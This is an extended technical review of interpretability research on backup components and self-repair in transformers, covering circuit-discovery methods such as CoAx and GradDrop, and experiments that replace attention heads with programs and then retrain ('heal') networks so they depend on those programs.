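Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", which makes them easy to interpret. They fixed the list before running any doses, so they couldn't pick directions to fit the results. But the list is not a random sample, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes only these directions. Directions without readable vocabulary may behave differently, and the study covers only four models, one task and one position in the text.

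The evidence for a straight line in particular is weak. The held-out doses lie between doses the team had already used, so any smooth curve through the original points would predict them fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues report this and describe the line as a good first approximation.

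The curve's exact shape matters less for the dispute about dormant backups, because any curve that starts to rise as soon as the core's signal weakens counts against a sudden switch. Averaging is a bigger problem. Each held-out point averages hundreds of statements, so a neuron that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, could still produce a smooth curve. Ruling this out would require dose curves for individual prompts.

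Ahmad and colleagues also allow that some components may have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only under ablation. They call this "genuine gating" and say their results don't rule it out.

### When a counterweight is also a backup

A component can be both a counterweight and a backup. The slope γ determines whether it is a counterweight, but whether it can help carry the behaviour without the core depends on "own", its contribution at a dose of 0. The Mistral neuron in the table produces the appearance of self-repair but isn't a backup, because its "own" value is negative on true statements, so removing it along with the core's signal would raise the margin.

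By comparison, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the same model has fitted values of own = +0.095 and γ = −0.093, averaged over true and false statements. In the intact model the two almost cancel, leaving a contribution of +0.002, so a researcher who ablated only this neuron would probably call it irrelevant. Once the core's signal is gone, the neuron contributes +0.095 in favour of the right answer. A straight line describes its response well, even though it looks like a dormant backup that has switched on.

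The IOI backups seem to be of this kind. In the intact model, they already supported the right name as a group, and Ahmad and colleagues' slopes suggest that most of them were already responding to the name movers. Calling these heads "dormant" is misleading, but "backup" is still accurate, since Gong and colleagues' joint ablation showed that they produce some of the behaviour.

A researcher can detect a counterweight without deleting anything by measuring its contribution at λ = +1 and again at λ = +½. For the Mistral neuron in the table, the line gives −0.80 and −0.60, and the difference between them gives the slope. A single measurement in the intact model gives only the sum of "own" and γ, which is close to zero for neuron 4907. A component with genuine gating would be even harder to find, because its contribution would be the same at both values of λ.

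Even if we know that another component was opposing the core all along, the ablation result still understates how much the core was contributing.

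## Finding the backups that ordinary circuit discovery misses

To find a circuit, researchers usually score every component of a model and keep the highest-scoring ones. Most methods score one component at a time while the rest of the model is intact. A primary component with a backup scores too low because the backup makes up for its loss, and the backup scores too low because the primary is still working.

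Gong and colleagues call a score "intact-state" if it depends only on three values for a component in the unablated model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone. They prove (Proposition 1) that such scores can't always distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. Their proof constructs a model in which the two have the same three values, although the backup becomes essential once the component it backs up is ablated.

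### A small model with a hidden backup

Here is a version of their construction with only two possible answers. The margin between them is

margin = 3 × [q + (1 − q)b]

where q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1 and 0 under ablation. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula because it does nothing.

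With the primary present, the margin is 3 regardless of b, so ablating the backup has no effect and the derivative with respect to b, 3(1 − q), is zero. The useless component n has the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so every score computed on the intact model ranks the two equally. Without the primary, the margin is 3b. Ablating the backup then lowers the margin from 3 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

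Ablating the primary alone doesn't change the margin either, so a search by single ablations would discard all three components.

Proposition 1 shows only that such a model can exist. Real backups are seldom completely dormant, so they may leave some trace in the intact model. The proposition also applies only to scores that treat components separately. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), raises a related problem for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. The effect that patching assigns to one component can contain hidden interactions with others.

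### Better gradients don't solve the problem

Ablating every component separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. This method runs the model on two prompts, calculates gradients once, and estimates every component's effect from the same calculation:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on the original prompt) × gradient

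AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching can greatly underestimate a component's effect. First, an attention head may be saturated, so that a small change in its input does nothing even though a large one would. Second, a component's direct effect may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers, so that a small error in either can reduce the estimate to near zero.

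Self-repair can cause this kind of cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2.0 and a later layer's response contributes −1.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the response by 5%, giving −1.995, the estimated total is 0.005, a twentieth of the true value.

To reduce this problem, Kramár's team developed GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example above, if the model has 12 layers, blocking the layer that compensates gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.005. The final estimate is about 0.19, which is too high but much harder to overlook. The paper highlights three neurons in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as GradDrop's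 largest corrections. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects.

GradDrop can therefore correct a bad estimate of a primary component's effect, but it still estimates the effect of changing one component in the intact model. For the backup in the small model above, the true effect is zero. Blocking the gradient through the primary's layer amounts to holding that layer at its normal output, so q stays at 1 and the backup's gradient stays at zero.

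Compensation can also occur inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, studied the scores that determine how a head divides its attention between tokens. The resulting weights must sum to one, so removing one score increases the weight on the others. In the cases they classed as self-repair, ablating the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They found such cases in every input and changed the gradient calculation to approximate the joint effect. Their correction handles compensation between the inputs to one head, but finding a backup name mover requires comparing different heads.

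### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, to measure each component both with and without the primary. It works as follows:

1. Choose a primary set S, such as the three name movers in the IOI circuit, and treat all the other heads as candidates.
2. Run the intact model on some sample prompts and record its logits.
3. Ablate each candidate u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
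4. Ablate the whole of S and record the logits as a new reference.
5. Ablate each candidate together with S and record the change from the new reference, δ(u|S).
6. Rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect has grown:

score(u) = E[δ(u|S)] − E[δ(u)]

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token, then averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, because it leaves the probabilities the same. Calculating E doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

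The subtraction prevents a head from ranking highly just because it is important in both states. It also distinguishes between some of the cases in Ahmad and colleagues' work. A counterweight that opposes the right answer half as strongly when the primary's signal disappears would get a negative score, because its effect has shrunk. A head that goes from contributing almost nothing to supporting the answer would get a positive score. But E is a squared quantity, so a head that starts to interfere with the answer can also score highly.

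The compute required grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The IOI test has 141 candidates, and each requires two ablation runs over the prompts. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the whole calculation took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

### The score for one primary and one backup

Suppose a less extreme model has these margins:

| Components removed | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
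| None | 3.0 | 0 |
| Backup | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Primary | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The separate losses add up to 0.5, but the joint loss is 2.5. The remaining 2.0 is the interaction between the two components. If the primary is ablated first, ablating the backup lowers the margin from 2.6 to 0.5. This loss of 2.1 is the backup's original 0.1 plus the interaction. Likewise, the primary's loss rises from 0.4 to 2.4 if the backup is ablated first.

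Proposition 2 in the same paper extends this to primary sets of any size:

δ(u|S) = δ(u) + the sum of I(R ∪ {u}) over every non-empty subset R of S

Here I is an interaction, meaning the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the single effects and all the smaller interactions. With three primaries, a candidate has seven interactions: three with single primaries, three with pairs, and one with all three. CoAx measures their sum without measuring each one. The sum doesn't show which primary a candidate backs up, and interactions in opposite directions may cancel.

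To get the score in the example, we need the size measure E. With only two possible answers, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared change in the margin, where p is the intact model's probability for the right answer. A margin of 3 makes p about 0.953 and p(1 − p) about 0.045, so

score = 0.045 × (2.1² − 0.1²) = 0.045 × 4.40 ≈ 0.20

The interaction gives the same result, since 2 × 0.1 × 2.0 + 2.0² is also 4.40. A component with no effect in either state scores zero.

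### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx could find the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues documented, without specifying which heads they were. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
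|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| GradDrop | Name movers removed | 0.779 |
| Change in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since GradDrop does almost as well as CoAx when researchers run it in both and subtract the scores. Despite an ROC-AUC of 0.941, CoAx ranks only four of the eight documented backups among its top eight heads, and six among its top twenty. GradDrop run only in the intact model ranks none of them among its top eight.

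These figures use zero ablation. With mean ablation, CoAx rises to 0.974 and single ablation to 0.753, so the intact model's scores are not as low as in the table, but the gap is still large.

The researchers also checked whether any equally damaging ablation would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer position, in how much ablating them reduced the margin, and in how much it changed the output. With these as the primary set, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

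CoAx therefore needs a good S, though not a perfect one. With only one name mover in S, it still reached an ROC-AUC of 0.94. Adding irrelevant heads to the three name movers did more harm, lowering the ROC-AUC to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by removing the name movers. To avoid this, Gong's team made a second reference list from the intact model alone. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. Five heads qualified, and three of them were documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

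That list also shows that the intact model contains useful clues for someone who already knows what a name mover looks like. Even without that knowledge, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives an ROC-AUC of 0.93 on the documented backups. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because the ranking compares each head with the primaries instead of scoring it separately. But the fact that two heads' outputs vary together doesn't show that one head can replace the other. Testing that requires an ablation.

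### Adding the backups to the circuit

Gong and colleagues then tested whether adding the heads CoAx selected made the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit, and compared how much margin each lost. Without added backups, the losses differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a difference of 0.50. The difference for the documented circuit was 0.30.

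This is a much easier test than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which covers every possible deletion from the circuit. A circuit can also do well on it without the right backups. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after removing the name movers reduced the difference further, to 0.18, although only one of the eight was a documented backup.

A separate experiment removed the name movers together with either the heads CoAx selected or the documented backups, then compared the results. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 per sentence, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced CoAx's selection. The paper describes CoAx's result as a close match, but on this measure it is only modestly better than random. The evidence is stronger for the model's whole output distribution, where removing CoAx's selection came nearly three times as close as removing random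 heads to the effect of removing the documented backups.

The team also repeated its freezing experiment with the selected heads. Holding them at their intact outputs reduced the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups, so they contribute to the repair. But freezing GradDrop's top eight heads reduced it by 1.36, even though none of them was a documented backup.

Part of the explanation may be that freezing also detects repair by heads that aren't backups. For example, a frozen copy-suppression head keeps suppressing the right name after the name movers are removed, which lowers the margin. CoAx would rank such a head low because its effect shrinks after the removal when it isn't frozen, so CoAx is better suited to finding replacements for a component than to accounting for all self-repair.

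### Other mechanisms and models

CoAx's ranking correlated positively with the repair measured by freezing in eleven of twelve tests in GPT-2 small. The tests combined four primary sets with three prompt formats. The agreement was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 overall, about 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

Gong and colleagues then tried the method on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. No one has labelled the backups in these models, so they used a simpler task in which the model sees a random sequence of tokens twice and has to predict the second copy. They took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used CoAx to choose ten more heads to remove with them. Across the eight models, removing all fourteen reduced the log-probability of the correct tokens 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the four plus ten random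 heads.

CoAx had less of an advantage over other selection methods. It produced the largest loss in four of the eight models, but single ablation produced a larger loss than CoAx in three. Averaged over model families, GradDrop in the intact model produced 6.9 times the random loss, slightly more than CoAx's 6.7. These results suggest that CoAx can find important heads in other models, but greater damage doesn't prove that it has found backups. In the IOI experiments, GradDrop's choices did a great deal of damage without including any documented backup.

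### Backups as OR gates

Chen and colleagues approach the problem without asking the researcher for a primary set. They describe a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, according to how a component responds to its inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. With two inputs, the outputs are:

| Gate | Both inputs present | One present | Neither present |
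|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Most circuit discovery uses noising, in which researchers run the model normally and corrupt one connection at a time. Corrupting one input changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate. In denoising, researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore one connection at a time. Restoring one input changes the output of an OR or ADDER gate but not of an AND gate.

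Researchers can therefore classify connections by running both procedures. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

Some noising methods find one input of an OR gate. If a search permanently discards the first input, the second becomes essential and the search keeps it. The order of the search therefore determines which input it keeps. Methods that estimate all the effects from one gradient calculation miss both inputs, because they don't re-estimate the effect of one input after removing the other.

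In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates almost always joined connections from heads with the same function, as expected of backup routes, while AND gates usually joined connections from heads with different functions. On IOI and two other tasks, circuits found by combining noising and denoising did better on the team's removal test than noising-only circuits with the same number of connections, and were about equally faithful. They also varied less between searches with different random seeds.

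The gate labels are less definite than the table implies because they depend on how many connections each procedure keeps. If noising keeps far more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so the team kept the two numbers about equal. The scheme also leaves out other possible gates, such as XOR, which responds when exactly one of two inputs is present.

Denoising is also poorly suited to finding backups that increase their output only when the primary fails, because it restores a component's output from the intact model. Backup name mover 10.6 adds only 0.07 to the IOI margin in the intact model, compared with 0.21 after the name movers are removed, so restoring its intact output would recover little of what it can do as a backup. CoAx measures the head after it has responded to the name movers' removal.

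### Backups that hide each other

CoAx can still miss a backup that has a backup of its own. Suppose the margin is 3 as long as at least one of three components is working. A researcher puts the first in S and ablates it. Ablating the second as well changes nothing because the third still works, and vice versa, so both score zero. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, which covers only interactions between one candidate and the members of S, because the only interaction here involves all three components.

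Researchers can add the backups they find to S and run the method again. Gong and colleagues note that a second round could reuse the measurements from the intact model, but they ran only one round in their experiments. Repeating the method would help when one backup is stronger than the others, since removing it could expose the next. It wouldn't help with two equal backups, because neither would rank high enough to enter S. Finding them would require ablating candidates in pairs, and the 141 candidates in the IOI test form 9,870 pairs.

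## Replacing a head with a program and retraining for behaviour alone

A researcher who claims to understand an attention head can replace the head with a surrogate instead of deleting it. The surrogate is a simpler mechanism that is supposed to do the same job. If the network then performs worse, the researcher can fine-tune it until the old behaviour returns. This is called healing. In plain healing, training rewards only the restored behaviour, so the network could learn to bypass the surrogate.

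### How a program head works

At position i in the text, an ordinary attention head writes

output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the residual stream. Here xⱼ is the stream at position j and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention the head gives to that position. The learned matrix W_V determines what the head reads there, and W_O determines what it writes. The head calculates the shares aᵢⱼ from the residual stream too, using two more learned matrices.

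A program head keeps W_V and W_O but takes its attention weights from a short symbolic program whose only inputs are the tokens and their positions. The program's rule might be "attend to the most recent quotation mark". In the text *She said "hello*, this rule selects the double quotation mark. W_V then extracts the type of mark, and W_O converts this information into a vector that raises the logit of a closing double quotation mark.

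The program explains where the head attends, but learned weights still determine what the head does with the information. A program head is also more rigid than the head it replaces, because its rule takes no input from the residual stream. It can't shift its attention in response to an ablation, as backup name movers do.

### The experiment on a small model

In the version of the paper dated 28 July 2026, Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens on two tasks. One was to close a quotation with a single or double mark to match the opening one. The other was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, so Somani could check all of them.

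The model's heads used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that gives many positions exactly zero attention. They attended to 1.33 positions on average, compared with the 3.5 they would have attended to under softmax, so a short rule had a reasonable chance of matching the heads.

To find the rules, Somani searched over programs that combine conditions on token identity, position and fixed offsets. The search tested each candidate on the isolated head and then in the surrounding block. A program passed only if the choice between the two closing tokens was correct on every input. It didn't have to copy the head's attention pattern, because different patterns can lead to the same choice. Even so, the accepted programs and the learned heads attended to similar positions. The number of positions both attended to, divided by the number either attended to, ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

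Plain healing restored the behaviour but left the programs removable. In one such run the KL divergence, presumably between the healed model's output and the original's, was 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. If the original gave the right token a probability of 90%, a divergence that small would correspond to a shift of about 0.1 percentage points, so comparing outputs would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

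The result is a useful warning, but the evidence is thin. Somani does not report how many plain-healing runs there were or how much of the margin remained without the programs. Somani says that healing "routes around" the program, but reports no test of whether this small model already worked without the replaced heads before healing. The bypass could have existed before healing, as Somani later found in a larger model.

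### Why the loss permits a bypass

A model with two routes shows how training could create a bypass. Let p be a feature from the program head and q a feature from another route, and let

margin = w₁p + w₂q

where training can change the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose both features support the right answer on every input, with p = q = 1. For a choice between two tokens, the usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights by

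Δw₁ = p / (1 + e^margin)

Δw₂ = q / (1 + e^margin)

Since p and q are equal, so are the two changes. If w₁ starts at 0.5 and w₂ at 0, the network initially depends entirely on the program:

| Gradient steps | w₁ | w₂ | Margin | Margin with p deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.75 |

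Before training, deleting p leaves a tie. After one training step, the network gets the right answer without it. After three steps, deleting p lowers the margin from 2.01 to 0.75 but doesn't change the decision. The second route alone now has a larger margin than the whole network had before training.

The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give a margin of 2 and the same loss, although the network depends wholly on the program in the first case and doesn't use it in the last. Training the network to match the original model's probabilities doesn't help, because the KL divergence reaches zero once the margin equals the original's, regardless of how much each route contributes.

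Other parts of ordinary training can favour the bypass. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, is lower for weights of 1 and 1 (a penalty of 2) than for 2 and 0 (a penalty of 4). A route's contribution also grows faster when its feature is stronger. If q were 2 instead of 1, each step would change w₂ by twice as much as w₁, and q would double the effect of that change, so the second route's contribution would grow four times as fast as the program's.

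But the updates are large only while the network makes errors or has low confidence. At a margin of 5, a step changes each weight by less than 0.01. Installing a surrogate that already works well therefore makes plain healing unlikely to build a new bypass, but it doesn't remove an existing one.

The bypass also requires q to carry information about the answer; otherwise, training w₂ couldn't replace the program. An experiment in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) illustrates this in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time. Disabling one pathway sharply reduced accuracy on two tasks. Retraining only the output weights recovered part of the lost accuracy on one task and very little on the other, where accuracy mostly stayed near chance. Healing a whole network can also change the earlier layers,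 and so create a useful q.

### Programs installed without retraining

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced heads in much larger models and describe no retraining, so their networks could not have learned a bypass. They showed a language model examples of each head's attention and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the attention pattern from the text. They then assigned each head the best-matching program from the resulting library, even if it had been written for another head.

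They scored the match between a head and a program by adding up the smaller of their two attention weights at every position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 0.7 and 0.3 between two tokens and the program puts all of its attention on the first, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. They then replaced heads with programs in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, starting with the best matches. The models kept their performance on six question-answering benchmarks with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced.

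Benchmark performance could survive at this level because the programs do what the heads did, because the benchmarks don't require those heads, or because other heads compensate within the forward pass. As a control, Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads in the same order instead of replacing them. Question-answering scores with programs and with deletions were nearly indistinguishable until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. GPT-2's benchmark scores therefore provide almost no evidence that the programs contribute anything in the 30% to 40% range.

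A small loss on any one benchmark would also be hard to detect, because each score came from 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, provides stronger evidence for the programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, at every level the team tested. In TinyLlama, the programs did better only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. The team suggests that the heads replaced first are mostly attention sinks, which put nearly all their attention on one uninformative token, often the first, and which a model can lose with little harm.

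In another control, the team gave heads programs from the wrong functional category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced. This shows that the choice of program matters, but not that the model needs the right one, because a wrong program feeds misleading information to later layers, which can do more harm than deleting the head.

Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benchmark results may reflect pruning, but still conclude that their method can almost completely capture the function of up to 30% to 40% of heads, which is more than the GPT-2 control supports. Somani set a stricter standard, accepting a program only if it gave the right choice on every input. But that standard tests whether a program can support the behaviour, and healing can still produce a network that doesn't need the program.

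### Where a behaviour goes after retraining

Other studies of retraining provide indirect evidence, because none of them installed a surrogate, retrained the network and then ablated the surrogate. But they show that quite different mechanisms can produce a recovered behaviour.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models. In DistilBERT (66 million parameters), zeroing the weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

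The near-total collapse means that DistilBERT had no working backup when retraining began, whereas GPT-2 small did when it lost its name movers. As the behaviour returned, the neurons most associated with place names also shifted between layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. The neurons that took on the concept tended to be ones that had already responded to similar concepts.

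However, removing half the neurons is drastic, and the damage may have had little to do with place names. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues also located the relearned concept by measuring activations, which shows where the information is but not whether the model's answers depend on it.

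A network's internal path can change even if its weights stay fixed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted a sparse autoencoder into GPT-2 small. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only the autoencoder. They trained one version to reproduce the activations it received and another to preserve GPT-2's final output.

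The two versions increased the model's prediction loss by almost the same amount, about 0.145. But training on the output alone left the activations much further from their original values at every later layer. It also produced different features with different random seeds, which suggests that many internal solutions can satisfy the same objective. When Braun and colleagues added a penalty for deviating from the original activations in later layers, the activations moved much closer to those of the intact model, and different seeds again produced similar features.

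The network couldn't bypass the autoencoder in the way Somani found, because the autoencoder sat directly in the residual stream and everything the later layers received had passed through it. The network could still process the autoencoder's output differently. Different activations don't prove that the computation changed in an important way, and Braun's team says only that it may have.

The clearest evidence that retraining can restore an old mechanism comes from Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with the wrong final name, which was random in one version and the repeated name in another, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs on the repeated-name version, the average margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. When they then retrained the model on correct sentences, name mover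 9.9 went back to copying the right name, more strongly than in the original model. The full circuit resembled the original, with some new heads.

This result is compatible with Somani's. Chhabra and colleagues corrupted the model through its training data and deleted nothing, so every head still had trainable weights and could recover its former role. A head replaced with a program has lost the weights that determined where it attended. Chhabra and colleagues also searched for the retrained circuit with the method used to find the original, which could make a circuit like the original easier to find than a different one.

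Their experiments with training on correct sentences alone fit the two-route example well. Three epochs of this training raised the average margin from about 3.5 to 11.56 and strengthened both backup and primary heads. Head 10.10, originally a backup name mover, began to act as a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Self-repair after ablating head 9.9 also increased for a while during fine-tuning. So rewarding the behaviour can make a network less dependent on a given head even when that head is working normally.

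GPT-2 small could already do the IOI task almost perfectly, which may be why retraining mostly strengthened what was there. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that their models initially did badly. Fine-tuning left most of the components in each circuit in place, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Finding the same heads before and after retraining is therefore weak evidence that they still work together the same way. However, these circuits came from a gradient-based search, which can miss backups.

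Two papers from 2026 make it harder still to infer a mechanism from restored behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* examined models whose behaviour researchers had changed by editing the weights to alter one direction in the activations. Later fine-tuning sometimes brought much of the old behaviour back, but it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning did change the weights more along the edited direction than along random directions, but these changes were almost at right angles to the ones that would have undone the edit.

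*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied training that makes models less likely to follow misleading cues in a prompt. The trained models still used the circuit that carried the cues. When a cue misled a trained model, patching the circuit's heads corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers.

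For two of the training methods, most of the improvement came from changes in layers before the circuit. Copying the attention weights of a block of earlier layers into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers, while copying those of the later layers reproduced at most 8%. A third method showed the same pattern in Gemma, but in Llama copying the later layers' weights reproduced about a quarter of the corrected answers. The training had largely changed the input to the old circuit, and most of the errors that still passed through the circuit involved cues absent from the training.

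## Training the network to depend on the replacement

If a network trained only to give right answers can bypass a program, an obvious remedy is to also train it to depend on the program. During training, the researcher ablates the program, measures how well the network still performs, and adds a penalty if it performs too well. Somani tried two objectives of this kind after plain healing produced networks that still worked without the programs.

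| Objective | Model | Result | Remaining escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain healing | 8,000 parameters | Behaviour restored | The network can do without the programs |
| Ablation-aware healing | 8,000 parameters | Each program individually important | A later head, new to the circuit, carries the behaviour |
| Core-aware healing, plus one round of replacing the new head | 8,000 parameters | Both circuits pass Somani's tests | None reported |
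| Core-aware healing, two attempts | GPT-2 scale | Some choices still wrong | Not reported |
| Core-aware healing, corrected and continued | GPT-2 scale | Every choice right | The network can do without both programs at once |

Somani describes these objectives in words, without formulas. The formulas below are reconstructions, and the released code may differ from them in detail.

### Penalties for single programs

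Let B be the loss for failing to reproduce the behaviour, and let m₋ₕ be the logit margin that remains when program head h is ablated. Plain healing minimises B alone. Ablation-aware healing minimises something like

loss = B + λ Σₕ φ(m₋ₕ)

where φ grows with the remaining margin and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum covers each program head, ablated on its own. A bypass that gives the right answer without program h keeps m₋ₕ high, so training now works against it.

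In the small model, this made each program head individually important. But when Somani extracted the circuit again, the behaviour ran through a later attention head that hadn't been in the circuit before. Somani doesn't explain how it worked.

One possibility is that the network needed the programs but didn't use their answers. Suppose a program head outputs p = +1 after a double opening quotation mark and −1 after a single one. A later head works out the type of mark for itself and outputs r, also +1 or −1. The network then computes

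score for double minus score for single = 2 × |p| × r

The program now acts only as an on-switch. Ablating it sets p to 0 and produces a tie, so the penalty disappears. But r determines the type of mark, so the network would still close the quotation correctly if the program output the wrong type.

Single ablations can also miss programs that the network could lose together. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are each 1 when a program is present and 0 when it is ablated, and

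margin = 3 − 4(p₁ − p₂)²

The margin is 3 with both programs present. Removing either one lowers it to −1, so each looks necessary, but removing both brings it back to 3. Something similar could happen in a real network if two programs write signals that cancel, because removing one leaves the other's signal with nothing to cancel it.

### Joint penalties in the model and the circuit

Core-aware healing penalises joint as well as single ablations, and does so in both the full model and the extracted circuit, which Somani fixed in advance. (The name has nothing to do with the "core" neurons in Ahmad and colleagues' study.) In the same notation, the objective is roughly

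loss = Σ_F [B_F + λ Σₕ φ(m_F,₋ₕ) + λ φ(m_F,₋H)]

where F is first the full model and then the circuit, and H is the set of all program heads.

The joint term detects the two programs that cancel, because the margin is still 3 after both are removed. Applying the penalties in the full model discourages routes outside the circuit, which a researcher can't find by running the circuit alone. Applying them in the circuit discourages routes inside it that the rest of the model normally suppresses. For example, a head might carry the answer in the circuit but have little influence in the full model, where another head suppresses its output.

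None of these terms rules out the on-switch, because ablating the program still produces a tie in both networks. Somani replaced the new head with a program too and extracted the circuits again, but limited this to one round. The final circuits for quotation marks and brackets contained no learned attention patterns. They made the right choice on every input, and each remaining connection mattered for at least one input.

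That last test deletes connections from the circuit while it runs alone, so it can't show that the full network depends on the programs. Somani reports that the circuits also passed a check for further migration, but gives no figures for how the full network performed without the programs.

The model's small size may also have helped. The number of learned parameters used to calculate attention patterns fell from 1,088 to 272, which suggests that programs had replaced most of the heads by the end, leaving few others that could take over the behaviour.

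### The attempt at GPT-2 scale

Somani's larger model is about the size of GPT-2 small and was trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. It differs from GPT-2 in three ways: its attention heads use sparsemax; its MLPs use LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant; and it has no LayerNorm. These changes are meant to help a solver, a program that proves or refutes mathematical statements, check the model's circuits.

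Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and Somani extended their method to sparsemax attention. Over 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, Somani gradually replaced all 25 LayerNorms with fixed rescalings, then merged the rescalings into the neighbouring weights. The prediction loss rose only from 3.197 to 3.206. An ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same set-up had a loss of 3.134. Removing LayerNorm also removes one source of self-repair, so any remaining compensation must come from the heads and MLPs.

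The task was again to close a quotation with the right mark. Somani used 1,280 different prompts, half needing a double mark and half a single one. Somani set none aside for testing, so the results don't show what would happen on other prompts. The circuit selected for this task contained two of the model's 144 attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0, and Somani replaced both with programs.
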